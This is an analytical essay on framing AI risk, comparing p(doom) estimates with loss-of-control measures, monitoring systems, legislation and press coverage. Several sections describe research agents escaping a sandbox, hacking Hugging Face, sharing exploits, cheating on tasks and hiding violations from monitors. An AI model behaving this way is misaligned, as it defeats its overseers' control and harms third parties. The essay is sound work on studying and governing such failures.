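Observers can agree on what happened in an incident and still disagree about how to classify it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts blamed a badly built test environment, since a perfect one would have contained the agents. The post replies that calling the incident anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. Both descriptions can be correct, because the breach required the agents to try to get out and the barriers to fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party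 impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and later as a misalignment problem too, so a count of misalignment incidents based on its classification would have excluded the breach in July and included it in September.

### Measuring how often agents misbehave

Researchers can give an agent the same task a thousand times and count how often it breaks the rules, without waiting for an accident. Suppose that on tasks that tempt an agent to cheat, one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 8%. If the runs are independent, the chance of cheating at least once in ten runs is about 10% for the first model (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 57% for the second (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

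Nobody could run such a test for doom. A difference of that size in cheating rates would matter to a company choosing a model, and a developer could use the cheating test to see whether a change in training helped. But cheating on a task is not the same as escaping control, and the rates would apply only to the tasks tested. A more capable model can also do more damage when it cheats, even if it cheats rarely.

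Researchers have also proposed warning signs. A list by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026), cited by Chin and colleagues, has seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that carry over wrongly to new situations, and drift in a model's behaviour. Meta's safety policy lists abilities that could make loss of control possible, such as doing AI research without human help, recognising a test, and behaving differently when monitored.

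The last two abilities on Meta's list could ruin the measurements, so the most worrying losses of control may be the hardest to observe. Suppose one generation of agents breaks the rules 100 times and monitors catch 90% of the violations. The next generation breaks the rules 200 times but hides the violations better, so monitors catch only 40%. The recorded number falls from 90 to 80 while the true number doubles. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect the model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

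### Three levers on one deployment

Stix and colleagues think researchers understand AI systems' abilities and inclinations too poorly to base precautions on them. They recommend focusing on a system's surroundings, which people can change today. They name three things to adjust: the deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with them).

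Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to reorder medicines. The hospital first considers the deployment context, which is high-stakes because a mistake could leave patients without treatment. It also has to ask whether a failure could spread. If forty hospitals use the same agent and supplier, a single fault might empty the supplier's warehouse.

Next, the hospital chooses the agent's affordances. The agent needs to see stock levels and send orders to the supplier. It doesn't need a web browser, a general email account or patients' names, so the hospital leaves them out. Finally, the hospital sets permissions for the remaining tools. The agent may read the stock database but not edit it, and may order common medicines up to a fixed daily sum. A pharmacist has to approve anything larger. An urgent order at three in the morning may therefore have to wait, and the hospital must weigh that delay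 against the danger of an unsupervised purchase. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future system might talk poorly informed staff into giving it more access, so the pharmacist on duty shouldn't be able to raise the limit just because the agent gives a good reason.

The hospital can take all these precautions without estimating p(doom) or even the probability that the agent will misbehave. Stix and colleagues give no such probabilities. The precautions would also limit the damage from an ordinary software error, so they are worth having even if fears of misalignment turn out to be exaggerated.

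These levers work only if the restrictions hold. OpenAI had already denied its agents internet access in July, but they obtained it anyway. A system that is good at finding security flaws may have different affordances from those on the administrator's list. The levers are therefore most dependable with systems too weak to break through the restrictions.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI described *Control Room*, a central system for stopping its research models. It covers training, testing and other research work, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Monitoring models check an agent's actions and written reasoning. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the computers that run the model check whether the job still has permission,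 and refuse if it doesn't. There is a delay because those computers briefly store recent permissions, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it is working again.

This is a real improvement, and other people can understand and test the claim, whereas they can't test a p(doom). But the 35 seconds start only when a person or system decides to stop the job. In the Hugging Face case, 68 days passed between the first unauthorised message and the alert that led OpenAI to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for an alert after the monitoring system detects something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or else they should pause the activity.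 The time from detection to pause is therefore about an hour, unless the monitoring models pause the job themselves, and these targets don't help if the monitors miss the problem.

Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company under pressure from competitors would save money by monitoring less.

The record since July is mixed. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, added barriers between its models and the internet, and extended its monitoring, but these measures didn't prevent another escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* recounts that a research model gained limited internet access, and the company had to pause the training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI has not reported any damage comparable to July's. It now trains its most advanced models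 with no live internet connection.

OpenAI relies on three kinds of safeguard: monitoring, training models to behave well, and security. If each failed one time in a hundred and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together one time in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The failures may well be related. A model skilled enough to get through a security barrier may also be skilled enough to mislead a monitor, and it is more likely to try either if its training went wrong. In the worst case, whatever defeats one safeguard defeats them all, and the chance that every safeguard fails is one in a hundred instead of one in a million. The agents in July also shared discoveries with one another, so a weakness that one found became available to many.

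Barrett and colleagues adapt a safety engineering method for finding such connections. An engineer diagrams the whole control system, including the people in it, and asks how each sensor, instruction and delay could lead to an accident even if every part works as designed. Control Room's stored permissions are the kind of delay the method is meant to find. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method can be applied to AGI or superintelligence, and that there can't yet be any evidence that it works for them.

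### What small failures can predict

Small failures can help predict large ones if they share a cause. OpenAI compares the Hugging Face breach to the racing game, where an agent also pursued a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. The racing agent could only waste time, but the agents of 2026 could break into other companies' computers. Anyone who took the racing game seriously could have predicted that more capable agents would cheat in more harmful ways.

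OpenAI also found a warning sign closer to the event. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it saw that unauthorised communication between agents and complicated forms of cheating had both become more frequent as training went on. However, the review used monitors that OpenAI had already improved with what it learned from the breach. These monitors are now good at recognising this pattern, but the next serious failure may look different.

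Predicting that agents will cheat is easier than predicting whether people will be able to recover. Suppose companies record 1,000 escapes and recapture the agent every time. The true share of escapes that can't be reversed might still be as high as 0.3%, because a run of 1,000 recaptures would then have about a 5% chance of happening:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 10,000 more escapes followed, a share of 0.3% would mean about 30 irreversible ones. This calculation assumes that future escapes resemble past ones. An agent much more capable than its predecessors would be a different kind of case, and nobody could say how different without a theory of what it could do. Engineers can therefore learn a lot about present agents from the 1,000 recaptures, but very little about superintelligence. This is the same reference-class problem that made it hard to justify a p(doom).

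Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly use the same incidents as evidence for their view. The damage was limited, the developer suffered for it, and stricter controls followed, which they would say is how people learn to keep control of a technology. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot", which implies that something worse may come. The incident fits either expectation, because minor failures are expected both by people who think they will lead to better controls and by people who think they will lead to disaster.

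### Too many alarms

If every deviation counts as a loss of control, people may stop paying attention. Stix and colleagues fear that "crying wolf" could persuade officials that the whole danger is remote and speculative. Judging by their cost threshold, the Hugging Face breach would be a deviation unless it caused at least $1.4 billion in damage, and nothing OpenAI has reported suggests it came close to that. The breach would then be in the same category as an agent that ignores an instruction and wastes an afternoon's work.

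The same problem arises inside a company. Suppose OpenAI's monitors check 100,000 jobs a month, of which ten are dangerous. If they catch all ten but also flag 1% of the harmless jobs, they produce about 1,010 alerts, and only about one in a hundred points to a dangerous job. If each alert took half an hour to investigate, staff would spend about 500 hours a month on them and would probably become less careful.

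Minor deviations are worth recording because they show which safeguards fail, but they need a scale that separates them from emergencies. Financial damage is a poor measure of near misses, because an agent that roams undetected for two months has exposed a more serious weakness than one that deletes an expensive file and stops when told to. Along with the damage, investigators could record how long an escape went unnoticed, whether the shutdown worked and whether the agent tried to prevent it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already has a public register of AI incidents, which lists the breach as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but only counting its entries would treat serious and trivial cases alike.

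### Forecasts of smaller disasters

People who prefer probabilities can learn from smaller events, just as people who study loss of control can. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook forecasts disasters short of extinction, and forecasters could also predict less severe events, such as how many companies will report an escaped agent next year. These questions resolve soon enough that a scoring rule can be used to identify good forecasters.

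Forecasters of small disasters face the same gap, since someone might predict the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks perfectly for ten years and still have no special insight into whether AI will kill everyone. The two approaches can use the same data, because a forecaster needs a record of escapes to grade predictions of escapes.

Loss of control has a narrower advantage: engineers can produce it on purpose. They can put an agent in a sealed test environment, tempt it to leave, change one barrier and repeat the test. A forecaster who wants to know how often AI causes mass deaths can only wait. But this advantage covers only dangers that begin with disobedient AI. If Nielsen is right that the main threat is people using obedient systems to make weapons, a perfect off switch would do little good if the person making the weapon controlled it. The equivalent experiments would test whether a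 system refuses dangerous requests.

### A probability of losing control

The two framings can be combined by estimating the probability of losing control, as Tegmark did in 2025, when he put it at 90%. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American project to build an atomic bomb. Before the first test, code-named Trinity, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Tegmark wants AI companies to make the same kind of calculation before they build superintelligence.

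Tegmark's number avoids some of the trouble with p(doom) because it refers to loss of control rather than every possible catastrophe, and it assumes that companies build superintelligence. A company deciding whether to build one needs that kind of conditional probability. But a listener still has to ask whose control Tegmark means and whether people could regain it.

A probability of loss of control is no easier to justify than a probability of doom. The physicists at Trinity knew a good deal about the reactions involved and could compare how quickly a fire in the air would gain and lose energy. Nobody has an equivalent theory of superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT used four games to measure how the success of weaker AI models in overseeing stronger ones changed as the gap in ability grew. The results are useful evidence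 about oversight, but turning them into a 90% chance that humanity loses control requires guesses about how far they extend beyond games, how large the gap will be and what other safeguards people will use.

Compton's limit matters more than Tegmark's exact figure. A 90% risk is 300,000 times the limit and a 0.1% risk is still more than 300 times the limit, so a company that adopted it would have to stop in either case. However, Compton's limit was for the death of everyone on Earth, and someone who thinks people could live well after losing control might reasonably accept a higher one.

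Companies cannot yet show that they meet any such limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document their safety measures before they continue a major training run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

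## What laws and governments use

The European Union and California both name loss of control as a danger in their rules for AI companies, but most of the duties in those rules depend on things that are easier to measure, such as deaths, money and computing power. Neither requires companies to keep the risk of disaster below a given probability.

### Who has to do what

The EU's rules on loss of control are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must assess four risks in every model the Code covers: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It works out how each could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risk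 acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The company sets its own standard for acceptable risk but must justify it to the EU's AI Office. It can also give its estimates in words, so "unlikely" could mean a 20% chance of loss of control at one company and a 0.01% chance at another.

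The Code sets no deadline specifically for reporting loss of control. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If an agent left its test environment but engineers caught it before it broke into anything or hurt anyone, the company might have to revise its risk assessment, but no fixed reporting deadline would apply.

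California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

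Developers must report any loss of control that kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. All developers of these models must report incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for failing to.

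The U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal defines loss of control much more broadly, but the definition has limited legal effect. A developer would break the law by refusing to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, or by releasing a model without having joined, but not because its model disobeyed an instruction. The programme would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any loss-of-control scenario. The bill wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

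MIRI nevertheless welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), because the testing would help the government keep track of a fast-changing technology. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no progress since the Senate referred the bill to a committee in September 2025.

| Text | Who must act | Main duties | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | companies that sign, for their most capable models | assess loss of control; proceed only if the risk is acceptable; report serious incidents | assessment before release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | none in the Code; under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
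| California SB 53 | developers of frontier models | publish a safety plan (large developers only); report critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | up to $1 million per violation (large developers only) |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | developers with revenue above $500 million | publish a safety plan; report critical incidents | 72 hours | up to $1 million for a first violation |
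| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | join federal testing; hand over code and data on request | before release | at least $1 million a day |

The Hugging Face breach shows how much the choice of reporting trigger matters. Counting from 19 July 2026, when OpenAI began investigating, a company bound by the Code would have had until 24 July to report the incident as a cybersecurity breach. The wording of SB 53 supports two readings. OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report, since nobody was hurt and it knew of no damage approaching $1 billion. California could reply that agents exchanging unauthorised messages were deceiving their developer to get round its controls.

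Both deadlines run from the day the company finds out, so neither would have started in May, when the first message appeared. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time.

Loss of control also appears in documents that carry no penalties. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, includes preventing it among its principles. Apollo Research found the term in some AI companies' voluntary safety policies.

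### Burnham's principle of human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham fears a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. The announcement gives no probability for this.

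The principle continues an established British approach. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed loss of control, misuse and societal harms as the risks to discuss at its AI summit in 2023. Britain will now use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Burnham wants countries to agree on four things:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
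- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

These are aims, with no deadlines or penalties yet. The government's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The institute's own advice shows why the first aim is hard to meet. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its letter as adding that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". No advanced model could meet that requirement if countries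 made it a condition of release, and companies could endorse it without changing anything if it were only an aspiration. The requirement that people can notice a problem and step in is easier to turn into a standard, because an inspector can measure how long a company takes to detect a misbehaving agent and shut it down.

Burnham also said that the speed and nature of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had made it possible, though the investigation was still under way. If the tools did what the hackers intended, nobody had lost control of an AI system, so the attack would fall under the fourth aim but not the principle of human control. The government's practical response is mostly ordinary cybersecurity, including a bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

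### The Sanders–Casar ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and based their case on loss of control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders' office, Sanders says that companies are "losing control of the technology they are developing" and Casar calls for a ban on systems "too powerful to control". The announcement cites the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but gives no probability of doom.

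The ban, however, depends on what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The ban would apply even if a company could prove it had such a system under control.

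Banning abilities has a practical advantage over banning uncontrollable systems. A regulator can test whether a system does a wide range of work as well as people do, but might discover that it is uncontrollable only by losing control of it. The disempowerment test has the same problem, because nobody can safely let a system try to disempower people.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, human-level performance across a broad range of tasks is enough for a system to count as superintelligence, a test that may cover too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence more narrowly. A system must match people across *most* tasks, work autonomously for long periods, and potentially be able to change itself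 in ways that could get around human control.

The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

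Some of the bill's supporters do talk about the likelihood of doom. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said in a personal capacity that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Scholz gave no percentage, but the statement implies a far higher p(doom) than most of the survey medians.

The sponsors also argue that companies can't be trusted to stop on their own. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to halt or delay work on systems they can't make safe, but the sponsors say in the announcement that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. That is an overstatement, since OpenAI had already stopped some training after the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, and the sponsors want a regulator to make those decisions.

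### Probabilities in official documents

At least one bill has included a p(doom). In March 2026 Sanders proposed halting the construction of AI data centres. A draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dated the day before he introduced it, quotes Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out. This is one of ten warnings at the start of the draft, most of them about jobs. The draft also quotes the 2023 open letter, which asked whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization".

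Under the bill, construction could resume once Congress had passed laws on matters such as safety reviews, job losses and electricity bills. Nothing in the bill depends on Hinton's figure, so builders would have the same obligations if he changed his estimate to 1% or 50%.

Forecasts have a more definite role in the EU Code, but they are forecasts of AI progress. The Code, written by Samwald and colleagues, requires companies to set danger thresholds for their models and estimate when the models will pass the next one. Companies can express this estimate as a probability distribution and draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can make forecasts of this kind.

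The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would go further and advise Congress on whether AI systems might "pose existential threats to humanity". Its evidence would come from tests of particular systems, so the programme would face the problem of predicting a catastrophe from small failures.

A p(doom) is also hard to use in law because it usually covers AI from every developer, while a regulator deals with one company or one model. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models. If the head of an AI company puts the chance of disaster at 25% and the company reports that its newest model poses very little risk, both statements could be honest, because the 25% might come almost entirely from competitors' models or models not yet built.

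### Why aviation can use a number

Regulators in some other industries do set limits on probability. In Europe and the United States, a failure of an airliner's systems that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, which in practice means no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance of the EU's aviation safety agency explains where the number came from. Past aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these were due to the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic system failures:

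(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of a hundred was an arbitrary assumption, but the other two figures came from accident records. An engineer can test a pump or a sensor thousands of times, calculate how often several parts would fail together, and compare the result with the limit. If the calculation is wrong, later accidents may reveal it.

Nuclear regulators have less experience to draw on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Power reactors around the world have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and five of them melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, which is worse than the benchmark, although most of these reactors were never subject to it. Even a few accidents can show that a type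 of reactor, or the people running it, is less safe than the calculations suggested.

Aguirre and Tegmark want AI companies to make similar calculations. Suppose a law said that nobody may train a model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a permanent loss of control. A company might estimate its model's chance at one in ten million, while an outside critic estimated one in ten. The regulator would have no accident rate to compare these with and no way to test the parts separately. If it accepted the company's estimate, companies would hire optimistic forecasters, but if it demanded proof, the limit would amount to a ban because nobody could supply any.

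Supporters of a ban might be content with that, but they could get the same result more openly with a bill like Sanders and Casar's. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would object to both, because either restriction would be based on a danger nobody can measure.

Under the EU Code, a company must define its thresholds for loss of control by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. For example, the company could decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once it copies itself to another computer in half of its test runs. Another laboratory could repeat the test to check the result. Someone still has to decide whether the threshold should be half or a tenth, and a rough estimate of the danger would help.

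### What each framing leaves out

Because the EU Code and SB 53 list weapons and cyberattacks separately from loss of control, they also cover people who use obedient AI to do harm. They are weaker on people who use it to gain power. The Code mentions concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider, but not among the four that companies must always assess. SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so it wouldn't cover a federal government that used obedient AI to entrench itself by legal means.

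SB 53 also leaves out gradual disempowerment, since a catastrophic risk has to involve a single incident. Even a sudden financial disaster might not qualify, because falls in share prices, such as the trillion dollars that markets lost in the 2010 Flash Crash, don't count as damage.

A p(doom) can include all these dangers if the speaker counts permanent disempowerment as doom. It can also give a legislature a reason to put AI ahead of other problems, as Jones's spending calculations illustrate. But a legislature can't turn it into a duty for a company. Suppose five companies each contribute two percentage points to a total risk of 10%. If one halves the danger from its models, the total falls only to 9%, and an inspector can't confirm that it fell.

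## What happens to each framing in public discussion

In September 2026, two warnings from people at Anthropic reached a mass audience within five days. One gave a percentage chance of human extinction, while the other described how people might lose control of a swarm of AI agents but gave no percentage. The reactions of the press and politicians are some evidence of how each framing fares in public, although the warnings also differed in many other ways.

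### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he didn't say how likely they think this is.

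Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of more than 10% within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models "low" and didn't explain how a future system might kill everyone.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that earlier warnings had reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", reached about a million people in two days. Hinton had also given a figure of 10% to 20% when he left Google in 2023, so a percentage from a famous scientist wasn't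 enough to cause a panic.

Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. By September 2026 at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and people who were already angry at AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against Hubinger's estimate.

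On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). This might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By the cost thresholds of Stix and colleagues, that would be a bounded loss of control, well short of doom.

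The White House rejected the warnings. On 14 September President Trump called the concerns a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). In a clip Rupar (2026) posted the same day, Vice President JD Vance said AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" seemed to him "a bit of a trojan horse". He also told Americans they should not be scared, according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). At the end of the month Vance complained of "doomerism" and said many Americans who think of AI imagine Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But he warned that the most advanced models already pose serious cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*.

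### How the claims changed in retelling

Coxon had given a date without a probability, and Hubinger a probability with a later date. Reports such as NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* quoted the two together, which made them easy to merge. This may be how Shendruk came to move Hubinger's deadline to 2030. If a risk of 10% were spread evenly over ten years, the part that fell before the end of 2030, about 4.3 years away, would be:

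1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%

The wrong date therefore makes the danger over the next few years look more than twice as large. The exaggeration may be even greater, because someone who considers existing models low-risk presumably expects most of the danger to come later.

Other reports dropped the number. Axios wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion. According to the summary of Brown (2026) in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, AI might exterminate humanity "within the decade", which could mean by 2030 or within ten years. Briefly's *Shut It Down* wrongly described Hubinger as a former employee, although his statement was remarkable largely because he still worked there.

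Public discussion can also turn a probability into a prediction. After Coxon told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Gary Marcus responded with a post titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). That headline doesn't contradict someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, because that person also expects people to survive. To dispute the estimate, Marcus would have to argue that the chance is much lower.

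Amodei wrote about what a swarm could be *capable* of if its abilities grew and its misalignment stayed the same. The headline of *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) kept his timeframe of 6 to 12 months but left out that condition, though the article explained that he meant a more capable version of the swarm. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised the scenario as agents that could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now". These distortions are milder than a wrong date but harder for a reader to notice.

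### False authority, distraction and self-interest

Shendruk mainly objects that Hubinger's 10% sounded like a measurement. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that readers have to trust the expert's reputation because there is no method to examine. For example, on 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied only "Wow. Oh my god." The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the exchange as typical of how little journalists questioned where such claims come from. According to Harford, Hinton also told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", but such a caveat is much easier to forget than the number.

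Shendruk and Harford both think p(doom) distracts people. Shendruk worries that it distracts them from the harm AI already does. She cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Harford worries that it distracts them from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, because he thinks the most dangerous risks are the ones people have stopped watching. The incidents show that present harms are real, but they don't show that people would pay more attention to those harms if nobody mentioned extinction.

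The third complaint is that the forecasts serve the forecasters' own interests. Harford tells the story of an astrologer to Louis XI of France who correctly predicted a death at court. The king decided to have him killed, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, which saved his life. Harford concludes that forecasts are sometimes not attempts to predict the future.

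Philip Ball thinks the AI industry has taught the public to see its products as the work of geniuses, too powerful for ordinary people to understand. He would challenge this whole picture rather than argue over probabilities. His objection applies equally to the loss-of-control framing, since calling a product "too powerful for anyone to control" also flatters it. Amodei's essay met the same suspicion as Hubinger's number. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) described "existential risk" as Anthropic's marketing department.

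Some of the facts don't fit the charge. Coxon was leaving the industry, and a company would not normally advertise "we have no plan" weeks before selling shares to the public. A company might still gain from seeming both powerful and honest, or from rules that slow its competitors. None of this shows whether the danger is real. But listeners who have only a speaker's word for a probability have good reason to ask about the speaker's motives, whereas they can check an argument regardless of who makes it.

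### The number as a badge

The term p(doom) also has critics within the AI safety community. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King calls it a shibboleth, a word that shows which group the speaker belongs to. People who fear AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and some give a high number partly to show that they belong. Their opponents call them "doomers" and can dismiss them all when one makes a bad argument.

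King also speculates that p(doom) is too much for a general audience because it combines two ideas most people find strange, putting a percentage on a unique event and extinction from AI. People who hear both together may reject both. King points out that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without centring the discussion on numbers. He recommends plain phrases such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

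Two years later Coxon used almost those words, and they spread further than any earlier warning of the kind. It is hard to say whether this supports King, because Axios thought the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it, and he used a percentage. Hubinger was also a senior insider contradicting the usual reassurances, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the percentage.

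A reader of King's post replied that believing AI might kill everyone marks a speaker as part of a group far more strongly than using the term "p(doom)" does. If so, avoiding the term would achieve little. King answered that people often react to words more than to ideas. For example, some reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities. Another objection was that if a speaker says only "it's risky", others will reply that every technology is risky and we are still alive, and the speaker can hardly answer without talking about probabilities. King accepted this, but would let the other side bring up probabilities first.

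Amodei had reached a similar view about tone by January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he blamed a backlash against AI safety on people who had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". His September essay avoided that language, but Vance was still talking about Skynet and "doomerism" two weeks later.

### What the number reveals

Defenders of estimating a probability can reply that insiders have to say what they believe when they give a number. Marcus thinks the extinction fears are absurd, but he liked that Coxon's thread "cast light on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking". Hubinger's estimate went further by giving journalists something specific to ask Hinton and Anthropic's managers about. The estimate is now on the record, so people can ask Hubinger in a year whether it has changed.

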